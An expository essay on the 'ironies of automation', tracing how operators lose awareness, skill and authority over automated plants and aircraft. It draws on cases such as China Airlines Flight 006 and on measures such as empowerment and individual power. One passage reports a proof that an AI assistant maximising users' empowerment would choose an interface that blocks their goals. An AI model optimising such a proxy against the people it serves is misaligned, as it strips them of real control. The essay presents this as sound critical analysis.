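# Ironies of automation: how more capable machines can leave operators with less control

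## What automation leaves for the operator to do

Automation transfers work from people to machines. In airliners, refineries and power stations the transfer is seldom complete, and someone stays to watch the machine, adjust it and step in when it fails. This remaining job can be harder than the one the machine took over, so the person in charge of a more capable system sometimes has less control of it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied how people run industrial processes, called this and related problems the "ironies of automation" in a short paper, *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is still the usual starting point, including for people who now supervise AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own). Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, but one of the clearest examples came from an airliner two years later.

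### An engine failure at 41,000 feet

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP, was nearly ten hours into a flight from Taipei to Los Angeles. An autopilot was steering, and a second computer, the performance management system, was moving the throttles to hold the speed. At about 10:11 Pacific time, the system advanced the throttles, but the outermost engine on the right wing did not accelerate. A minute and a half later, that engine flamed out.

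The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the rest largely from the flight recorder. Its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) explains that an aircraft with a dead engine on one side swings and rolls towards that side, and that a pilot corrects this mainly with the rudder. The 747's autopilot did not use the rudder and could only roll the aircraft the other way. Its roll control was limited to the equivalent of about 22 degrees of turn on the control wheel, and it reached that limit over the next few minutes as the wheel moved from between 6 and 10 degrees left to nearly 23 degrees left. The captain was watching the falling airspeed. His hands were not on the wheel, and he did not routinely check its position.

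The pilot disconnected the autopilot 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the trouble began, to lower the nose faster. By then the aircraft had rolled more than 45 degrees to the right. It dived into cloud, where he lost track of which way up it was. He regained control only at 9,500 feet, after the aircraft had come out of the cloud with parts of its tail missing. Two of the 274 people aboard were seriously injured.

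The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, and cited over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause. It also concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The engine failure was not itself an emergency. The same engine had lost power on two earlier flights, and both had continued to their destinations.

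Several terms here have stricter meanings in engineering than in everyday speech. The *operator* is the person responsible for a running system who can act on it, such as this captain or someone at a refinery's control desk. In *supervisory control*, which the crew exercised for most of the flight, a person sets goals and monitors while a computer carries out the moment-to-moment control. A *trip* is an automatic shutdown or protective action that starts when a measurement crosses a limit. On the 747SP, a breaker disconnects a generator once its engine's rear compressor slows to 42 percent, and the flight engineer saw the light showing that the dead engine's breaker was open. An *interlock* is a device or logic that blocks an action unless stated conditions hold. The performance management system, for example, could not couple to the autopilot below 2,500 feet above the ground. An *override*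 is an operator's act of cancelling, blocking or countermanding an automatic action, such as blocking a trip that would stop a pump. In a *takeover*, planned or forced, the operator resumes control from the automation, as the captain did at 10:14:50.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge describes designers who want to remove operators because they consider them unreliable and inefficient. But designers make errors too, and she thought these could be a major source of operating problems. She had no figures because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish. Designers can also automate only the tasks they know how to specify. Operators must do the rest, often start-up and handling abnormal conditions, and designers may have given little thought to supporting them in that work.

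Manual skill declines first. Bainbridge cites studies of process operators moving a plant from one output level to another. An experienced operator makes very few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to the new level, while with an inexperienced operator it oscillates around the target. The difference is largely in judging how big a correction to make and when. That judgment fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a controller may handle the plant like a beginner when the controller fails. Such an operator also has trouble reading the plant's response, because a swing in output after a correction could mean either that the plant is faulty or that the correction was wrong. Taking over by hand also requires more skill than an ordinary shift, since something has usually gone wrong already.

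She gave no measurements of this decay, and controlled experiments came later. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA study of automated cockpits, Wiener and Curry (1980) had only the impressions of airline trainers, who reported perceptible skill losses in pilots who used automatic equipment extensively. One training manager had doubled the en-route training time for first officers who moved from the highly automated Lockheed L-1011 to the older Boeing 707, though he complained of complacency rather than lost skill. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had cited lost flying skill.

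Operators' knowledge of the process also fades without use. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a worry that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills.

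Knowledge of the plant's current state fades even faster. It consists mostly of predictions and decisions the operator has already made, such as "that tank will fill soon, so leave the valve alone until it does," and it takes time to build up. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over from a computer immediately has to act with very little of this knowledge.

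Bainbridge gave two reasons to doubt that closer watching would help. The first was that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She based this on the work of Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s by having people look for occasional signals on a simulated radar display during a two-hour watch. Her conclusion is stronger than his result, since accuracy fell by only about 10 percent in the first half hour and more gradually afterwards. Her second reason was that people stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log does not cure this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

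In *Ironies of Automation*, a retrospective that reuses Bainbridge's title, Strauch counts Flight 006 as an example of monitoring that deteriorates over long hours. Strauch took part in the investigation, but the NTSB considered monotony, boredom and fatigue and decided that the captain's performance did not show them. He was alert but looking at the wrong instrument. Strauch also says the autopilot sounded an alert and disengaged itself, whereas the NTSB says the captain disconnected it, so the board's version is safer to rely on. The flight is weak evidence about vigilance, though it is good evidence that automation can hide a problem.

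Even an attentive operator cannot verify the computer's decisions as it makes them, and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. The owners installed the computer because it decides better than a person, working faster and using more variables and more exact criteria. If human judgement was inadequate for the decision, it is unclear why it should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task. I think it is impossible only for some decisions, since a result is often easier to judge than to produce. An operator who could not calculate the best temperature schedule for a batch of chemicals may still see that the vessel is too hot. But they need to know the right temperature for that stage, and Bainbridge pointed out that this takes special training or special displays.

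### Her remedies

Bainbridge did not recommend a return to manual control. She wanted alarms to help people who must notice rare events quickly, and if necessary alarms on the alarms. But she knew that too many flashing red lights confuse people. This was already a large problem in aircraft. Wiener and Curry give 188 warnings and caution alerts for the Boeing 707 and 455 for the 747.

Automation should also fail obviously. A controller that compensates for a developing fault hides it until the controller can no longer compensate, which is close to what happened on Flight 006. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor the variables they control for unusual movements, and she rejected "graceful degradation", in which a machine's performance declines gradually, as a goal for computers. Wiener and Curry describe a Pan American 707 whose autopilot disengaged so smoothly at 36,000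 feet that the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before it recovered. Where an operator must check a computer's decisions in detail, Bainbridge wanted the computer to use methods and a pace that a person can follow, even if that is less efficient.

Bainbridge proposed that operators maintain their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Some operators practise without asking. She knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators switched it to manual, and Wiener and Curry found that many pilots regularly turned off the autopilot to maintain their skills. Where hands-on control is impossible, operators need simulators. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a high-fidelity one. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has imagined, so she wanted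 training to cover general strategies for solving problems. She found it odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

Frequent alarms keep operators thinking about the plant all day, which gives them practice they don't get when the plant almost never needs them. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

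### Systems that can stop and systems that cannot

Bainbridge's remaining remedy means the operator does not have to take over. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, the automation should shut the process down, and the operator can look for the fault afterwards. This works only if the system has a safe state to stop in. An aircraft in flight has none, and some plants are too complex or too costly to stop, so operators or automation must stabilise these systems while they run.

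How operators and automation should share the work depends on the time available. Researchers classify these divisions of work into levels of automation. If the process can be left for several minutes, an operator has time to diagnose the problem and act manually. If a failure runs its course in seconds, as it can in a pressurised-water reactor, the response has to be automatic and reliable, whatever the expense. Bainbridge wrote that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot achieve this and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For cases in between, operators can gain time with heavily practised manual responses, and automation can take any actions they have no time for.

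The distinction also affects how much harm a false trip does. A plant that restarts easily loses some production. Wiener and Curry describe a false trip on a Swift Aire Nord 262 just after takeoff from Los Angeles in 1979. The aircraft had an autofeather, a device that senses a loss of engine power and turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind, partly so that a hurried crew will not shut down the wrong engine. A broken hydraulic hose triggered it on a healthy engine. The crew then shut down the other engine, and the aircraft ditched in the Pacific, killing people on board.

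During takeoff, an aircraft passes from one class to the other within seconds. In another of their cases, a false stall warning started on a Texas International DC-9 at Denver at about 150 knots, just as the crew were due to raise the nose. They abandoned the takeoff while they still could. The aircraft overran the runway and much of it was wrecked, but nobody died. If the warning had been genuine, continuing the takeoff might have been far worse.

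Even when a system can be stopped, someone still has to recognize that it should be. In 2010 an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms sounded almost at once in the control room in Edmonton, Canada. According to Strauch, the operators thought the alarms indicated a column separation, a break in the flow inside an intact pipe, which is corrected by increasing the pressure. They ran the pumps twice, for nearly an hour and a half in total, and pushed more oil out through the rupture. The supervisors they called in agreed with their diagnosis. More than 17 hours passed before an employee at the site told them what had happened.

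### Awareness, takeover and authority

Bainbridge's argument covers three ways operators can lose control, and each needs a different remedy. Operators may lose *awareness* of what state the system is in or what the automation is doing. They may have that awareness but lack the *ability to take over*, because their skill has faded or there is too little time. Or they may know what to do and do it competently, but the automation does something else because they lack *effective authority*, the power to have their commands carried out when they and the automation conflict.

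In accidents, problems with awareness and problems with takeover tend to be hard to separate. Strauch describes the cruise ship Crown Princess, whose captain and staff captain had entered the wrong sea state into the automatic steering, raised a steering limit to silence its alarms, and left the bridge. The second mate knew nothing of this. He saw the ship turning too sharply, disconnected the automation, as operators learn to do, and steered by hand. His corrections enlarged the swings until the ship heeled 24 degrees and 298 people were hurt. Strauch considers this almost exactly the oscillating takeover that Bainbridge predicted. The behaviour matches, but it is harder to attribute to faded skill, because the mate lacked the relevant facts from the start and investigators also faulted the crew's training in the navigation system.

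The automation on the ship and on Flight 006 disengaged when the mate and the captain disconnected it, so authority was not the difficulty in either case. Bainbridge mostly assumes that operators can disconnect automation. She mentions interlocks as a way to counteract human error and quotes an observation that busy operators overrode a computer more often, but she does not discuss automation that keeps acting against a command. Wiener and Curry came closer when they remarked that automating the stop-or-go decision at Denver would have put it in the hands of a distant software designer. Most documentation of lost authority comes from later accidents, though the ones Strauch collects concern awareness and takeover.

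### What remained unresolved

Strauch, writing more than three decades after Bainbridge, doubted that anyone would resolve the ironies soon. Nobody can guarantee that a complex automated system is free of faults, so regulators and the public will keep demanding a human operator, who will be left with the tasks the automation doesn't do. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) had come to much the same view in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, where they wrote that the ironies persisted although the technology had become faster and more reliable.

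Strauch's most telling evidence is an error that recurred in three landings, even though airlines and regulators read accident reports closely. Each time, the pilots relied on an autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust to hold a chosen speed, and did not notice that it had stopped doing so. A DC-10 landed in New York in 1984 about 30 knots too fast. A Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam in 2009 slowed to 107 knots when the crew had selected 144, and a Boeing 777 reached San Francisco in 2013 about 20 knots too slow. The autothrottle had malfunctioned in the first two cases. In the third, it stopped controlling speed after the pilots reduced thrust by hand, as it was designed to do, and only a small visual cue showed the change.

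He puts much of the blame on training. Designers keep adding functions, and airlines have little financial reason to teach more than the regulator requires, so many pilots learn how the automation works on their own during ordinary flights. Thirty years before the San Francisco accident, Bainbridge had proposed occasional manual flying as a remedy, but the airline involved discouraged it.

Yet accidents became rarer over the same period. Strauch recalls that two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States around 1983, but when he wrote, the most recent fatal one involving a commercial jet was the 2013 crash. He credits better hardware, software, procedures, oversight and training, and systems that warn pilots of terrain and other aircraft. So the ironies can coexist with a large overall gain in safety. It is much harder to say how often they cause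 an operator to lose control, because both retrospectives rely on published cases, which rarely include takeovers that go well.

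## Measuring control: options on paper and options an operator can use

The captain of Flight 006 could have countered the roll with the rudder, but he did not use it because he did not realise how far the aircraft was banking. An engineer listing the aircraft's controls would have counted the rudder among the captain's options, but it was no help to him during those few minutes. Anyone who wants to add automation without reducing the operator's control therefore has to say whether they mean to preserve the options the operator has on paper or the options the operator can use.

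The *formal option set* is all the outcomes that the equipment and rules let an operator choose. *Exercisable control* is the part of that set a given operator can bring about in the time available, with their knowledge, skill and authority. Automation usually enlarges the formal option set, since a computer can hold a process at settings that nobody could hold by hand, but exercisable control may grow or shrink.

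### Information, time, skill and authority

An operator can fail to use an option because they lack information, time, skill or effective authority. The information they need includes the state of the system and which command would have the desired effect.

Moderate weaknesses in all four can together make failure likely. Suppose an operator clears each obstacle 74 times in 100 and the four are independent. The operator then gets the intended outcome in only about 30 attempts out of 100 (0.74⁴ ≈ 0.30). To succeed in about 90, they would have to clear each obstacle about 97 times in 100. Real obstacles are not independent. For instance, an operator who lacks information spends time looking for it. It is therefore safer to measure success at the whole task than to multiply separate scores.

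### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced *empowerment* in 2005, with organisms and robots in mind. It uses information theory to measure, in bits, how much an agent's actions could influence future states. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of a goalkeeper who stands in the middle of the goal before a penalty, ready to move either way. The paper informally describes empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of states that the agent can bring about next. Empowerment is zero if the outcome is the same whatever the agent does.

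The formal definition treats the system as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the input and the resulting states as the output. The mutual information between an action A and a resulting state S is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the entropy of the state, which measures how uncertain the state is before the action is known, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Empowerment is the maximum of I(A; S) over all possible ways of choosing actions, which engineers call the channel capacity.

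In a deterministic system, each action has exactly one result, so H(S | A) is zero and only H(S) remains. H(S) is highest when all n reachable states are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ n. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that an agent's empowerment in such a system is therefore the log₂ of the number of distinguishable states it can reach. A panel with 4 outcomes gives 2 bits, one with 16 gives 4 bits, and each doubling of the outcomes adds one bit.

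Unreliable machinery reduces an operator's control. A two-position valve gives the operator 1 bit of control if it always goes where the operator sends it, about 0.71 bits if it goes to the wrong position one time in twenty, and none if it does so half the time.

Missing information can also lower empowerment. A switch's "up" position might open a valve in one mode and close it in another. An operator who knows the mode has 1 bit of empowerment. An operator who does not know it, and for whom both modes are equally likely, has none, because "up" is as likely to close the valve as to open it. Salge and colleagues give the general result that an agent that cannot tell the system's states apart never has more empowerment, on average, than one that can.

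However, the figure does not reflect an operator's skill. Salge and colleagues point out that the maximisation assumes a controller free to choose actions in any way, whatever the agent's usual behaviour, which in effect means an ideal user. If a supplier adds an operating mode that nobody on the site understands, and the existing commands still work as before, empowerment cannot fall, because an ideal user can ignore the new mode. It rises if the mode leads to any new state. The figure therefore leaves out problems the mode might cause in a real control room, such as a longer menu or confusion when someone enters the mode by accident.

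One response is to measure what the agent's actual behaviour achieves. According to *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026), Capdepuy's thesis *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2011) separated potential empowerment, the capacity defined above, from "actualized" empowerment, the information that a specific way of behaving transmits to future states. Ji and colleagues call the second kind *effective empowerment*. In their example, a hiker standing on a peak with many trails below has high potential empowerment, while effective empowerment comes from going down different trails to different places.

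In their definition, an agent has a set of skills, each a way of acting that responds to events as they unfold. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the skill the agent uses, picked at random, and the state that follows. Potential empowerment is the highest value that any set of skills could achieve. On a panel with 16 outcomes and 4 bits of potential empowerment, an operator who has mastered three procedures with clearly different results would have an effective empowerment of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

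This measure is closer to the control an operator can use, but it doesn't account for what the operator wants. Three procedures that reliably produce the wrong results also score 1.6 bits.

### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from goals instead. They designed their measure as part of an objective for AI systems, but the definition fits any person acting on any system. For each goal on a list of possible goals, C is the probability that the person would attain it if they pursued it. Heitzig and Potham discount C for delay. Where there is a fixed deadline, C can simply be the probability of attaining the goal in time. *Individual power* is then

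I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list. Nobody needs to know which goal the person actually has. Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits, the same as the empowerment of a deterministic system with k outcomes. A goal that the person attains only sometimes adds less than 1 to the sum, and the exponent ζ (zeta) controls how much less.

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from conditions that they think any measure of power should meet. Adding an unreachable goal must not change power. Shifting probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, so that a choice between two certain outcomes gives more power than a choice between two coin tosses. This requires ζ to be greater than 1. Power over two unconnected systems must equal the sum of the power over each. The probability of succeeding in both is the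 product of the separate probabilities, which a logarithm turns into a sum.

These conditions do not fix ζ any further, and Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 by symmetry. If a person fully controls which of k outcomes occurs, their power is log₂ k. If chance alone decides, so that each outcome has probability 1/k whatever the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is −log₂ k when ζ = 2. The argument is neat, but it isn't based on how operators perform or how much harm their mistakes do.

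They also prove how their measure relates to empowerment in the simplest case, a single choice in which every outcome is a goal and ζ is 1. Individual power is at least as high as empowerment if the person always picks the best action, but it can be lower if they make mistakes.

### Four outcomes against sixteen

An invented example with ζ = 2 shows how far apart the two figures can be. A manual plant offers four outcomes, and its operator attains whichever one they pursue with probability 0.95. Automation raises the number of outcomes to sixteen but lowers that probability to 0.30. Better displays, more training and more time to act then raise it to 0.90.

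| Plant | Outcomes | Chance of attaining each | Options (bits) | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 4 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1.85 |
| Automated | 16 | 0.30 | 4.00 | 0.53 |
| Automated, with good support | 16 | 0.90 | 4.00 | 3.70 |

For the manual plant, the sum is 4 × 0.95² = 3.61, and its log₂ is 1.85. For the automated plant, the sum is 16 × 0.30² = 1.44, and its log₂ is 0.53. The automated plant's operator has four times as many options as the manual plant's, but about as much power as someone with 1.4 certain outcomes. With good support, the same equipment gives the operator as much power as 13 certain outcomes. Heitzig and Potham's full definition also counts the plant's present state as a goal already attained, which would add 1 to every sum and leave the ranking unchanged.

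The automated plant scores higher than the manual one when the operator's chance of attaining each outcome exceeds about 0.475. This threshold is half of 0.95 because, with ζ = 2, having four times as many outcomes makes up for halving the chance of attaining each.

Few plant managers would accept that exchange. At the break-even point, the operator fails more than half the time, and the formula counts a failure only as a missed goal, whether the result is a spoiled batch or a fire. A higher ζ makes the formula stricter, and at ζ = 10 the break-even chance rises to about 0.83. A lower ζ can reverse the ranking. With ζ = 1, the poorly supported automated plant has 2.26 bits and the manual plant has 1.93. The order changes at a ζ of about 1.2, which Heitzig and Potham's conditions allow. Anyone who uses the formula to compare designs should check whether the ranking changes with ζ.

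Ji and colleagues found a similar conflict between the number of options and their reliability. In one of their examples, an agent can reliably reach two destinations from one starting point. It can aim for three from another, but often ends up at the wrong one. The first starting point has higher empowerment, but if the agent learns only later which destinations are valuable, it does better on average from the second.

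### Why long menus are harder to use

More options also take longer to choose among. In the early 1950s, the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman measured how quickly people responded when one of several lights came on. Response time rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of equally likely lights doubled. The Hick–Hyman law is usually written as

T = a + b log₂ n

where n is the number of alternatives, a is the time needed however few there are, and b is the extra time per bit. Going from 4 alternatives to 16 adds 2b. In laboratory tasks b is often around 0.15 seconds, so the extra time would be about 0.3 seconds.

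An operator with several minutes to act would not notice the difference, so the law alone cannot explain a fall from 0.95 to 0.30. It matters more when the operator has only seconds or has to make many choices in a row. But the law describes favourable conditions, in which people know all the alternatives and a clear signal shows which one to pick. Reading through an unfamiliar list takes time roughly in proportion to its length, so sixteen entries take about four times as long as four. Working out which outcome to aim for takes even longer.

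Heitzig and Potham reach a related result by considering mistakes instead of delay. They model a person who is r times as likely to pick the intended option as any particular wrong one. With k options, the chance of picking correctly is r / (r + k − 1), and individual power is highest when k is (r − 1) / (ζ − 1). With r = 20 and ζ = 2, again for illustration, four options give 1.60 bits of power, nineteen give the maximum of 2.40, and a hundred give 1.50, which is less than four give. Empowerment, however, would keep rising with every added option.

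Heitzig and Potham did not test this model of error on people. The problem with the break-even point also recurs here, since in the model a person facing the supposedly ideal menu of nineteen options picks the right one only 53 percent of the time. A designer could accept that error rate for a music player, but hardly for a reactor.

### Why high empowerment guarantees so little

Empowerment needs no list of goals and no model of the operator's mistakes, so it would be convenient if a high value implied high individual power. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that the guarantee runs only the other way. They connect the two measures through *goal revelation*, the number of bits that an observer who watches what happens would learn, on average, about which goal the person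 was pursuing. If there are N equally likely goals, revelation cannot exceed log₂ N. The result is a chain of bounds:

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information transmitted by the person's actions ≤ empowerment

The floor exists because people who usually get what they want give their goals away. An observer can guess the goal from the outcome and will usually be right. Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates wrong guesses to missing information, converts this into a minimum for revelation:

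B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), where e = 1 − 2^I / N

Here e is an upper limit on how often the observer guesses wrong, and h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. B is zero if e reaches the error rate of random guessing. The formula applies only when no outcome satisfies two goals at once.

A goal can affect the system only through the person's actions, so the outcome cannot contain more information about the goal than those actions transmit. Empowerment is the maximum information that any of the person's possible behaviours could transmit, so their actual behaviour cannot transmit more than that.

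In the invented example, the floor is 1.38 bits for the manual plant, 2.56 bits for the well-supported automated plant, and 0.01 bits for the poorly supported one. In that last plant, an individual power of 0.53 therefore gives almost no guarantee that the outcome reflects what the operator was trying to do.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show with two constructions that the guarantees fail in the opposite direction. In one, a person has three steps to reach one of four goals, and an assistant chooses between two interfaces. The useful interface lets the person reach any of the goals and gives them 3.70 bits of empowerment. The other blocks all movement towards the goals and gives the person seven switches that affect nothing they care about. At each step they can flip one switch or none, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences and 9 bits of empowerment. An assistant that maximised empowerment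 would therefore choose the useless switches. This is a concern because some researchers propose training AI assistants to raise their users' empowerment. In a control room, the equivalent would be software that lets operators rearrange and recolour every display but stops them changing the feed rate.

Ji and colleagues prove a similar result for cases where some states matter more than others. In these cases, an agent can have arbitrarily high empowerment but almost no ability to adapt to the rewards it encounters.

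The other construction swaps the results of two commands. On the original interface, the person attains whichever of two goals they pursue 90 percent of the time, and otherwise ends in a failure that gives no clue to the goal. After the swap, they get the other goal 90 percent of the time and the same failure otherwise, so they never get what they want. The outcome identifies the intended goal as well as before, so revelation is still 0.9 bits. Empowerment is also unchanged.

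This assumes that the person keeps using the same commands. An operator who discovers that two controls are crossed can learn to compensate, so on an ordinary day the loss might be brief. It would be more serious if the operator used those controls only in an emergency.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also tested how well the measures agree in environments that weren't designed to separate them, using 1,000 random environments with 50 starting states each. In every state, the person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, all of which counted as goals. The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest revelation in 57.8 percent of the environments, and the state with the highest revelation also had the highest floor in 41.8 percent. A random pick among 50 states would match only 2 percent of the time, so the agreement is fairly good, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare it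 to a coin flip.

Real control rooms are likely to do worse than the random environments, which contained no swapped commands and no functions irrelevant to every goal. Suppliers do add functions that few operators need. The paper is also very new, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that a language model carried out the mathematical derivations, though they take responsibility for them. The two constructions, at least, are simple enough to check by hand.

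### The model of the human and the list of goals

A measurement of individual power is only as accurate as the analyst's model of the operator. The two automated plants in the table have identical equipment, and their individual power differs by more than 3 bits only because the analyst made different assumptions about the operator. A supplier who assumes an alert, well-trained operator can make almost any design look good. Analysts can address this by estimating the probabilities from trials with real operators, but that is difficult to do.

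Individual power also depends on the state of the system. An operator who does well on an ordinary shift may do badly just after the automation has failed, and averaging over all shifts would hide this because failures are rare. For operators who may have to take over, individual power should therefore be estimated at the moment of takeover, with the knowledge and time they would really have.

A bad model can credit the operator with what the automation did. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) gives a minimal example of a system that follows a schedule set from outside. An analyst who mistakes the schedule for the agent's choices calculates 1 bit of empowerment, while the correct model gives zero. The same mistake is easy to make with plant records if they do not show whether a person or a program opened a valve.

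Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can also distort the result, by accident or through manipulation, because some goals come in many more variations than others. Suppose that a plant operator can produce any of fifteen grades of product or shut the plant down safely, and can attain each of these sixteen outcomes with probability 0.95. With ζ = 2, the operator's power is 3.85 bits. Losing the ability to shut the plant down lowers it only to 3.76 bits. Counting each grade as two goals, one for each of two package sizes, would then raise it to 4.76 bits.

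Heitzig and Potham suggest avoiding the list of goals by treating every possible state of the system as a goal. But the result would then depend on how finely the model divides those states. They also mention weighting goals by how likely the person is to have them. That could give even less weight to a safe shutdown, which operators seldom want but may sometimes need urgently. A critical outcome like this needs its own minimum probability, so that gains elsewhere in the sum cannot make up for a shortfall.

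## Choosing which functions to automate and how far

Designers usually automate a plant or aircraft one function at a time, choosing for each which parts of the work the machine does and how freely it acts. For example, a plant might control its temperature automatically while its operator decides when to shut it down. Since the 1970s, researchers have built scales to describe these choices and run experiments to find when more automation starts to reduce the operator's control.

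### Ten levels

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the best-known scale in 1978, in a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. The table paraphrases the simplified version that Sheridan and two co-authors gave in 2000.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
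| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries out its recommendation unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own logic calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

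The operator's position changes sharply between levels 5 and 6. If a busy operator fails to respond, the machine does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Levels 7, 8 and 9 give the machine the same freedom to act and differ only in what the operator learns afterwards. The scale therefore combines the machine's authority to act with the information the operator receives, and the level number alone may not show which of them a design has changed.

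### Four stages

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed out that machines also do work before and after a decision. They divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. In a hospital, software might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis and recommend a treatment, which an infusion pump then delivers. The hospital could automate the diagnosis completely and still leave the treatment to a doctor.

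The *degree of automation* is how much of a task the machine does, counting both which stages it covers and how independently it acts in each. It can rank only some designs. Automating a later stage as well, or automating the same stage more fully, raises the degree. But an automatic diagnosis followed by a manual choice of treatment can't be ranked against a manual diagnosis that triggers an automatic treatment.

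A simple plant alarm and an autopilot show how the two schemes differ.

| | High-pressure alarm | Autopilot holding a heading |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Automatic: reads a pressure sensor | Automatic: reads the heading |
| Analysing it | Automatic but simple: compares the reading with a limit | Automatic: calculates the deviation |
| Selecting a decision | Manual | Automatic for the bank angle, manual for the heading |
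| Carrying it out | Manual | Automatic: moves the control surfaces |
| Level out of ten | 1 | 7 or 8 |

The alarm proposes no action, so it gets the lowest of the ten levels, the same as having no automation, but the stages distinguish the two. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) ranks an alarm that names the specific problem above a general "master alarm", and a system that also advises on the response above both.

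The autopilot's level depends on which decision is being rated, since the pilot chooses the heading and the autopilot chooses how to hold it. Even for holding the heading, the level is debatable. On Flight 006, the control wheel moved in front of the captain as the autopilot corrected the roll, so a designer could call the system level 7. But the captain would have had to look at the wheel to learn anything from it, so for him the system was closer to level 8.

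### Which part of the task to automate

Mica Endsley and David Kaber tested the stages separately in 1999. They divided a simulated control task into monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and gave each part to the person, the computer or both. Thirty people carried out the task at different levels of automation. The automation periodically failed, and the participants had to continue by hand.

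Automating the implementation of actions improved normal performance most, but people who had not been implementing actions themselves recovered less well when the automation failed. Automating the selection of options improved performance only slightly, but it reduced workload and improved *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening in a system, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Results were worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone, so sharing a function is not always a safe compromise.

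The participants were doing an unfamiliar task in a laboratory, and an experienced operator might recover better. Still, the results are a reason not to choose automation based on its routine benefits, because the part of the task that gained most also caused trouble later.

### Eighteen experiments and the lumberjack effect

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They ranked each experiment's conditions from least to most automated, with manual control lowest. They then ranked the same conditions by their results, giving two conditions the same rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

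Kendall's tau compares the two rankings. It is +1 if every step up in automation comes with a higher result, −1 if every step comes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no relation. The table gives the averages. "After a breakdown" means the automation stopped completely and people had to do the task by hand.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | under 0.001 |
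| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The benefit to routine performance is well supported, but the drawbacks are less certain. Five of the nine experiments found that people did worse after a breakdown if the automation had been doing more, three found little or no relation, and one found the opposite. The tests were also one-tailed, so they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would have doubled the p-values, and only the routine benefit would still have passed the usual 5 percent threshold.

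Wickens named this pattern the *lumberjack effect*, because a taller tree falls harder. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) says that automation helps when it is correct and hurts when it fails. The weaker form of the claim is that a highly automated system may lose more performance in a failure because it was performing better beforehand, in which case the operator may end up no worse off than with less automation. The stronger form, which the meta-analysis tested, is that performance after the failure is lower than with less automation.

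Onnasch and her colleagues thought that the harm begins when automation goes from analysing information to selecting a decision. They reasoned that people who choose actions themselves keep a better understanding of the situation. In the six experiments that compared designs on either side of that boundary, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90.

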